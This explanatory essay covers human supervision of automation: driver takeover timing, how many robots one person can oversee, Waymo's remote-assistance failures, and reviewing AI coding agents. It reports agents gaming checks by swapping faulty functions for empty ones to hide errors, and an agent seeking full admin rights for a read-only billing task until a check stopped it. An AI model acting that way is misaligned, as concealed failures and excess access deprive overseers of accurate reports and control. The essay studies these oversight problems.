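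Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have grown used to its help and become less careful when it was off, rather than losing a skill. This matters because a reminder or feedback on each doctor's detection rate might be enough to change a habit, while a lost skill takes practice to restore. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups unaided on comparable patients.

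### Earlier warnings

An earlier warning directly extends the time budget, but the car needs information about the problem sooner. At 70 mph, an 18-second warning requires information about a hazard more than 560 metres ahead. A map can provide this for the end of a motorway or planned roadworks. For a car that has just broken down in the lane, Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and vehicles that alert one another.

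Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then worsen if it becomes too long, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This would help if the car could identify the slow drivers. If it predicted the average of 2.7 seconds for everyone and added a six-second buffer, the ten drivers in the earlier example who needed nine seconds would still be late.

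Giving the warning in stages could make it easier to warn drivers early and still be believed. The system might first tell the driver to put down the phone and look up because roadworks are approaching, then use sound and vibration when it hands over control. By then, the driver would have finished the slow physical preparation. Pipkorn and colleagues varied only the timing of a fixed sequence, so their results are better evidence for starting early than for any particular set of stages.

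### Regular practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea seemed laughable, giving them simulator practice. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She saw their behaviour as a sign of how much people value a skill they can rely on.

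The practice has to match the skill. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without their usual displays, since flying by hand while the computer still navigates would leave the weaker skills unused. Rehearsing one version of a failure is not enough, as the Air France crew's training showed. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors should teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems, such as keeping the aircraft stable before trying to explain the alarms.

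Practice is easiest to arrange for professionals. An airline can schedule simulator sessions, and a hospital can have doctors perform some examinations without AI, though it would have to weigh the benefit against any growths they miss. Car owners have no instructor and are not required to practice. Zhang found that drivers took over one second sooner on their second attempt, which shows that even a little experience helps, but both attempts were in the same experiment, and the improvement may not last until the next real emergency.

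### Machines that reach a safe state unaided

A machine that can make itself safe does not need a person to respond within seconds. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, for example, require a car to bring itself to a stop if its driver does not respond to a takeover request. A driver who is very slow to respond, or even asleep, then causes a delay or an obstruction instead of an immediate crash.

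Whether a fallback is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings. An undersea robot can hold still, but a car that stops in a fast lane becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Ford drivers hit. The car may need to reach the shoulder, which requires sensors, steering and brakes that still work after the original fault. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying stably. On Air France 447, a system that held a suitable nose angle and thrust for one minute might have kept the aircraft level until its speed readings agreed again. Designers would have to show that such a system was safe in turbulence and when other combinations of sensors failed.

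The system must also detect that something is wrong. The A330's autopilot detected that its speed readings were inconsistent, whereas BlueCruise in San Antonio did not respond to the stopped car. In the second case, a fallback is useless unless a separate system, such as emergency braking, detects the hazard. More sensitive triggers would catch more failures but cause more needless stops, which have their own drawbacks and risks.

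A machine with a reliable fallback handles the first few seconds of an emergency itself, so the supervisor no longer has to stay alert and in practice for an emergency that may never happen. The supervisor instead decides what should happen afterwards: whether the car can resume its journey, whether the robot should try a different tool, or whether someone needs to go and look. These decisions use human judgment and local knowledge, and can usually wait until the supervisor understands the situation. Remote supervisors can make them despite a delay in the connection, even if they weren't watching that machine when it stopped.

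## How many machines one person can supervise

A person who does not have to watch one machine constantly can supervise several. Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise at once the fan-out. Estimates vary from less than one machine per person to dozens, mainly because researchers and companies expect the supervisor to do very different jobs.

### Neglect time and interaction time

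Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an equation relating fan-out to how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, and how long the supervisor spends interacting with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, set out a version that uses neglect time instead of the first quantity. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used as a measure of its autonomy. Interaction time, IT, is how long the supervisor needs to get it working acceptably again. While one robot runs unattended, the supervisor has time to deal with NT/IT others. Counting the first robot as well gives:

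fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an undersea robot can turn nuts for ten minutes before it needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 10/0.5 + 1, or 21 robots. The supervisor deals with the first robot, moves to the second, and reaches the 21st after ten minutes. When that one is running again, the first is due for attention. With a 22nd robot, every robot would wait 30 seconds in each round.

Neglect time can end suddenly, as when a motor fails, or gradually, as when small navigation errors add up. If it ends gradually, someone has to decide when performance is no longer acceptable. A manager can therefore raise the fan-out by accepting worse work, without improving the robot.

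The equation also assumes that the supervisor is busy every second and switches instantly between robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the undersea supervisor below that level would reduce the limit from 21 robots to 14. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Even without the 70% ceiling, adding five seconds to each interaction would reduce the limit from 21 to 18.

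### Robots that wait

Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that a robot in trouble often has to wait. The supervisor may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed the problem. They added this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each undersea robot waits one minute before every interaction, one person can supervise only seven robots (10/1.5 + 1 ≈ 7.7).

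This version counts all the time a robot waits as time the supervisor has lost. That is reasonable when the supervisor is free but has not noticed the robot. It seems to overstate the loss when the robot is in a queue, because the supervisor is then doing useful work on another one. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person could manage.

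The experiment had 12 participants. Most had military or flying experience, but none had operated drones. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, with seven unexpected changes of plan in one 30-minute session and 13 in the other. Each participant used one of four planning aids: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline for drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

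Including the waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the aid. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because people hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. People who received recommendations became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not effectively control even four.

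Only three people used each aid, so the experiment is weak evidence about which aid is best. The finding about unnoticed problems is more secure because the proportions did not differ significantly between the aids. That finding suggests that designers could raise the fan-out by making a robot in trouble easier to notice, without making the robot more capable.

The drones that fired unless a person vetoed them lost the least capacity, but that doesn't measure how well people supervised them. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2006 report by Cummings and Mitchell on people controlling four drones found that this kind of automation led operators to destroy more targets by mistake. The drones waited less, partly because they no longer needed anyone's approval.

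### From two vehicles to a hundred

Other experiments have produced very different numbers. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz measured how long people took to understand and fix the problems of semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, and concluded that one person could feasibly control two of them in desert or woodland. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled up to eight ground vehicles or 12 aircraft. In an experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people could redirect up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance deteriorated.

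Cummings and Guerlain noted that air traffic controllers also cope well with up to about 17 aircraft. The similarity may be a coincidence, since each airliner has a crew who fly it and can question a bad instruction, whereas a missile only needs a new target now and then. It would be unwise to conclude that people have a natural limit of 16 or 17 machines.

Two drone experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues show how unstable such results can be. In 2002, people supervised one, two or four simulated drones. They destroyed the most targets per missile and understood the situation best when the automation asked for approval before acting. Their awareness declined as the number of drones rose, most severely when they controlled the drones by hand. A 2004 experiment again compared approval with a veto system, using two or four drones, and approval no longer gave significantly better performance.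 Participants hardly used the automation in either condition.

At the other extreme, Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots in an urban setting. This is consistent with the smaller numbers because the fan-out equation assumes that each robot works independently and needs its own share of attention. If one order can send 20 robots to surround a building, the group needs roughly as much attention as one robot. But the supervisor then knows less about what each robot is doing and may be unable to correct one in time.

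### More people than robots

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study robots in search and rescue, arrived at a much more cautious rule:

people needed = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1

Murphy and Burke's staffing rule calls for one person per robot, one per payload, and one safety officer for the whole operation. A payload is equipment that someone has to operate or interpret, such as a camera. One robot searching rubble with a camera therefore needs a driver, someone to study the pictures, and a safety officer. Three such robots need seven people, because they share the safety officer. Murphy and Burke treat the rule as a starting point, and planners can merge or automate roles once they have shown that it is safe.

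The undersea example allowed 21 robots per person, while this rule allows less than half a robot. The fan-out equation estimates how many robots one person can keep working, whereas Murphy and Burke want enough people to protect the team and any bystanders and to use what the robots find. A rescue robot may drive well by itself and still pass a survivor whom nobody notices on the screen.

The rule would be too expensive for a fleet of delivery robots on a quiet campus. But it is a useful check on any plan that applies a fan-out from a simulator to a dangerous place, because simulated robots can't injure anyone.

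### Why queues grow so quickly

When machines call for help at unpredictable times, the average workload can hide long delays. Suppose one supervisor handles requests that arrive at random and take varying times to answer, averaging s seconds. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction u of the time, then:

average wait = s × u/(1 − u)

When requests take up 50% of a supervisor's time, the average wait equals the time it takes to answer one request. At 90%, it is nine times as long, because the supervisor has little free time to clear a backlog. Sharing requests among many supervisors makes waits much shorter, because a machine waits only if all of them are busy. The table compares one supervisor with a pool of 70 for requests that take 30 seconds on average. The figures for the pool are approximate.

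| Share of time that supervisors are busy | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | Almost none |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 40 seconds |

A large pool can therefore be busy nearly all the time and still answer quickly, as long as requests are independent. If one event causes many machines to send requests at once, the calculation no longer applies. Seventy people who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 800 machines send requests at the same moment, the last will wait almost six minutes. Those 800 requests would take up only 0.4% of the pool's capacity for the day, so a manager could not detect the delay from the average daily workload.

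### How remote assistance works

Driverless taxi companies rely on pools of this kind. *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the system at Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, who replies with advice that the car's software can follow or reject. Agents do not monitor the cars between requests. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

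Connection delays are much more serious in remote driving, where a person operates the vehicle from a distance, than when a stationary car is waiting for advice. If pictures take a quarter of a second to reach the driver and commands take another quarter to return, a car at 35 mph will travel about eight metres between an event and the start of the response, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph, it will travel just over two metres.

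In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports the one-way delays they disclosed.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not reported |
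| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to the car | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's staff found these differences alarming and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledged that no study or federal standard had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When a car has stopped to wait for guidance, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than the time the agent takes to understand the scene. The research on remote driving is more relevant to Tesla, which told Markey that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

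The investigation also found that about half of Waymo's agents worked abroad, some in the Philippines, and that these agents needed a local driving licence but not an American one. This is a more serious concern than the delay, because agents answer questions about traffic rules, which differ between countries. Good training could make up for the lack of an American licence, but a licence would give outsiders some evidence that an agent knows American traffic rules.

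### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo said that on 17 February 2026 it had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one agent for every 43 cars. It did not say how long a typical request takes. If each takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute, or one per car every 21 minutes. The fan-out equation gives the same result, since 43 cars per agent requires a neglect time of about 21 minutes. Keeping the agents busy less than 70% of the time would allow one request per car every 31 minutes. Cars on the road could send requests more often, because the whole fleet is never out at once.

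It is hard to tell from these figures how independent the cars are, because the same staffing would fit cars that need help on every trip or only once a week. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles and gives more than 400,000 rides a week. If seventy agents each answered two requests a minute around the clock, they could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or roughly one for every three miles and more than three for every ride. The true number is probably much lower, because a company needs spare agents for busy periods.

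All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how many requests their cars make, the only figure that would settle this. They may have commercial reasons. A raw count could also mislead, since a car that sends an unnecessary request and waits safely is behaving better than one that proceeds on a guess. A useful disclosure would separate requests that changed what the car did from those that only confirmed its plan, and include how long the cars waited.

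The ratio of 43 cars to one agent also can't be compared with the results from drone experiments, because people in those experiments were responsible for noticing trouble, while Waymo's agents are responsible only for the questions they receive. If a car makes a mistake without recognising it, no agent is watching, however many the company employs.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. A car that asked would wait for the answer. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) set out what happened:

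| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Cars detect the first dark signals and have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above their normal level, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
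| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is nearly two per car. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it could not be sure in every case that the car needed the help it received.

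The San Francisco County Transportation Authority gave the city's side in a summary of a public hearing in March. SFCTA (2026) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, although the city's is much more specific about the harm.

| | Waymo's filing | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Long stops | 1,593, by some of the 829 cars in the area | More than 1,500 stalled robotaxis |
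| Cars that staff or others had to retrieve | Fewer than 4% of stops, so no more than 63 | At least 63 |
| Cars that emergency workers moved | Two that Waymo knew of | At least two |
| Effect on emergency services | Waymo would not speculate | At least three cars got in the way, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking crews on their way to two fires |

One of those fires was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond to them in one case. Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to the hotline for emergency workers, which also held up the people trying to clear the road. According to the filing, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That suggests the cars can usually recover, but it doesn't show how long they blocked the road, which Waymo declined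 to tell the hearing.

If 70 agents had each been answering one request every 30 seconds, they could have handled 140 requests a minute. Waymo's own figures suggest that this should have been enough. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the blackout, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if 7,000 crossings had all happened within one hour and each had required an answer, the agents would have received about 117 requests a minute. So the assumed capacity must have been too optimistic for that evening. Fewer agents may have been available, each answer may have taken longer, or cars may have sent many other requests as traffic seized up.

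In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause, a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He had seen companies with such systems, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move until they have dealt with the one in front, and the blocked traffic can produce new requests in the meantime. Smith was speculating, and Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm or rule this out.

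He also questioned whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should be classified as Level 4, since a Level 4 car should reach a safe state without help. Several companies told Markey that their cars pull off the road if they can't reach an agent in time. Waiting at a junction was a sensible precaution for one uncertain car, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars followed the same rule.

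Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small. It has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and a way to mark blackout areas so that cars there ask less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals need not contact an agent.

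Waymo has dealt with the overload mostly by removing human checks. That may be the right choice if agents nearly always confirmed what the car already planned to do, because their approval then added little but delay. Waymo has not said how often agents told a car to wait, a figure that would show whether the checks prevented any accidents.

The remedy also applies only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake or a flood could prompt thousands of questions that no engineer has prepared for. Smith pointed out that if the blackout had taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have received any assistance. For such events, the company needs a safe default that doesn't depend on an answer, and enough people on the ground to move stuck cars.

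### The school bus in Austin

In Austin, Texas, an agent did answer, but the answer was wrong. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB reconstructed the next few moments partly from video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

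1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

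Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, so the agent's mistake was no worse than what several drivers at the scene did. But the Waymo car had stopped correctly and would presumably have stayed there if the agent had said yes. Much like a false override, the agent's answer replaced a safe decision with an illegal one.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff cited this incident as a reason to doubt that. The assurance is plausible when an agent recommends a route and the car detects a pedestrian in the way. It is much weaker when the car needs an agent to tell it something it cannot determine, such as whether a bus's signals are active, because it then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

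Markey's staff also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent's location in Michigan makes both explanations less likely. A delay of a fraction of a second could not explain the answer, because the bus's signals were active before and after the question. The agent may have had a poor picture, misunderstood the prompt or answered too quickly. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause.

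### Separating software errors from human ones

The January incident was one of many. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Districts in both cities asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school.

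Waymo had already found a fault in its software, which it described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator. Its cars were designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements. The software could then wrongly classify a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and declared a recall in December.

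That correction came two months before the agent's wrong answer in Austin, so it can't have been a remedy for that error. The two errors need different solutions. In the software fault, the software determined that the car should go, and better agents could not have prevented this unless the car had contacted them. In the January case, the car did contact an agent, and a better prediction of traffic would not have changed the agent's reply.

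Regulators now have to work out how many of the later incidents belong to each type. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

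### Checking the people who answer

Waymo could ask two agents about every school bus and let the car go only if both say the signals are off. School buses probably account for a small share of requests, so this would add little to the agents' work. Asking two agents about every request would halve the number they can handle, from 140 a minute to 70.

Shared errors would limit the benefit of adding a second agent, as they do when a person checks a machine. Suppose an agent wrongly answers "No" for ten out of 1,000 buses with active signals. If a second agent's errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 buses. But if half the mistakes came from glare that would mislead anyone who saw the same picture, about five of the original ten would remain. Another camera angle, or a few more seconds of video, might then help more than another person.

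The car could also follow a stricter rule and stay stopped until the bus drives away or the car's own sensors clearly show that the arms have folded back. It would sometimes wait needlessly behind a parked bus. That is far less serious than hitting a child, but a fleet that waits too readily can block a street, as happened in San Francisco. A time limit, after which the car sends a new request with a current picture, would reduce that problem.

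None of these measures would show how often agents are wrong. To measure this, the company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal work, as airports do when they insert artificial weapons into X-ray images. The test should include plenty of buses with active signals, because agents who rarely see one may miss it, as Wolfe's searchers missed rare targets.

Accuracy and staffing will both matter more as fleets grow. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. Keeping one agent for every 43 cars would take about 465 agents on duty. The present 70 could give each car 30 seconds of help only once every two hours and 23 minutes. A larger pool of agents would smooth out random variations in demand better than the present one does, which could tempt the company to assign more cars to each agent. People who supervise many AI agents face the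 same temptation. Assigning more cars to each agent would cause hardly any extra delay in normal conditions, but the next citywide failure would leave more cars waiting for each agent.

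## Reviewing the work of AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent usually has more time than a driver or a pilot, but far more to check. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to give an accountant at the company read-only access to the company's cloud computing bills. The engineer specifies which systems the agent may use. The agent may present a plan for approval, then ask permission for individual actions, such as running a command. While it works, the engineer can read its log or a summary. Afterwards the engineer inspects the result, perhaps by testing what the accountant's login can do.

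Each step an agent takes is a chance to catch a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which staff gave an agent a task that involved access to an account's bills. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. A busy engineer might have approved the request, since an administrator can also read the bills.

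| | Partly automated car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | The road | Plans, permission requests, logs and finished work |
| Time to respond | Often a few seconds | Often hours or days |
| Amount to check | One scene at a time | Thousands of words or lines of code |
| What an error looks like | The car drifts or fails to brake | Often the same as correct work |

Reviewers have this extra time only while a mistake can still be reversed. An engineer can spend a day reviewing code that nobody has installed yet, but reviewing a command that deletes a database can't prevent the loss once the agent has run it.

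### Too much to read, and errors that look right

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case in which researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to check the answer on a map.

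Checking only the answer can be a mistake, though. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

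In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the graph looks reasonable. The lead researcher could quickly check for larger errors by plotting the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. Passi and Singh think designers should give supervisors selected cues like this instead of complete logs. But the plot might not reveal a one-frame shift, so a cue that works well for one kind of error can falsely reassure supervisors about another.

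The end of a log is also a poor place to look for the cause of a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

These findings favour checking early, before later work builds on a mistake. They are weaker evidence about how easily a supervisor could spot one, because an AI model did the tracing and Wang and colleagues examined only failures. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, and investigating them all would waste a lot of a supervisor's time.

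### One engineer and half a million lines of code

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI agents to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, and at times he had about 64 copies of it running at once. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, an assumed but reasonable pace, then:

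535,496 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,700 lines a day

48,700 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 122 hours of reading a day

Fifteen people reading eight hours a day could just about have kept up with the agents. That estimate is based on the size of the old program, but the change Sumner finally accepted added just over a million lines, which would nearly double the reading. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines in a minute, which would take one person more than three hours to read.

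Sumner did read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he relied mainly on other checks.

| Check | How it worked on Bun | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which turns code into a working program | Produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | Ran an existing suite with more than a million individual checks | Behaviour that no test covers |
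| Comparison with the old program | Matched each new file to the original | Mistakes already in the original |
| AI review | Gave every change to at least two separate copies of the model, with instructions to find faults | Errors that the writer and reviewers all overlook |

Sumner spent most of his time supervising the process. He tried it on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. Later, some agents hid errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Correcting each case by hand would have taken much longer and would not have prevented new ones. Before accepting the new version, he also confirmed that the tests were running, since a skipped test can look like a passed one.

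The new version passed every test on all six types of computer system, but it introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that customers receive. The developers' own version therefore worked, and the translation would have looked faithful to anyone comparing the two files. The agents also copied a counting error from the original, and it caused crashes after another mistake lowered a limit.

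Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But translation is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision, because the old program defined the right behaviour. Bun's tests could also run on either version because they were in a third language. An engineer who asks for a new feature has no old version to compare it with. If the agent also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

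*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats software as something of an exception because a program can check much of the output. The report notes that in law, checking requires a qualified practitioner. A law firm that produced contracts at Bun's pace would still need lawyers to read them.

### Approving one action at a time

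When an agent asks permission before each action, people find it hard to take hundreds of similar requests seriously and tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This is called approval fatigue, and it means that such agents may offer less control than they seem to. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests.

That figure doesn't prove fatigue, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which is more revealing. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare what the agent intends to do with what they want. When the agent asks to run a single command, they may have to work out its purpose themselves. Some rejected plans probably had no error, since users can also change their minds after seeing one.

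To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional software testers for what the testers thought was a general coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Catching 13.6% is much worse than Wolfe's baggage searchers managed, even when only one image in 100 contained a target. The setting may explain some of the difference, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a dangerous command could not destroy anything of theirs. The decline during a session might also partly reflect differences between people, if those who clicked through requests fastest also saw the most of them. Still, requiring approval for every action would look like a dependable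 safeguard only if the experiment had enormously understated people's vigilance.

Many users stop approving every action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that measures its oversight by the number of approvals it requires may therefore be pushing its staff to switch the checks off.

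### How habits change with experience

Experienced users tend to monitor an agent's work instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research, new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate rose with experience from 5% to about 9%.

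The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users have not simply stopped watching. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise as users stopped approving each step, even if they paid the same attention. Neither figure measures how many mistakes people caught. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

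*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that code reviewers also approved more of AI agents' work as they gained experience reviewing it. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. When the researchers pooled all 11,429 reviews and sorted them by reviewer experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller increase is the safer estimate because it compares each reviewer's later record with their own earlier one.

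Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue. Yu and colleagues think these changes are more consistent with habituation, in which repeated good experiences lead people to inspect less, than with a reasonable increase in trust.

In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of human-written code changes and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. Approval rose only for agents' changes, so reviewers had not become more lenient about code in general.

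The reviewers may still have been right to approve more of the agents' work. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The fall in comments doesn't show that reviewers became less careful, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, but the two rise together, and half of the reviewers had completed 17 reviews or fewer. A count of the bugs that reviewers let through would be much better evidence. If that count stayed level while approvals rose, reviewers had probably adjusted well to better code.

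### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's ironies to this work in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities needed to oversee it. Users have to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, following the plan and foreseeing harm, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can absorb it. People respond by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues also expect users to lose skill over time.

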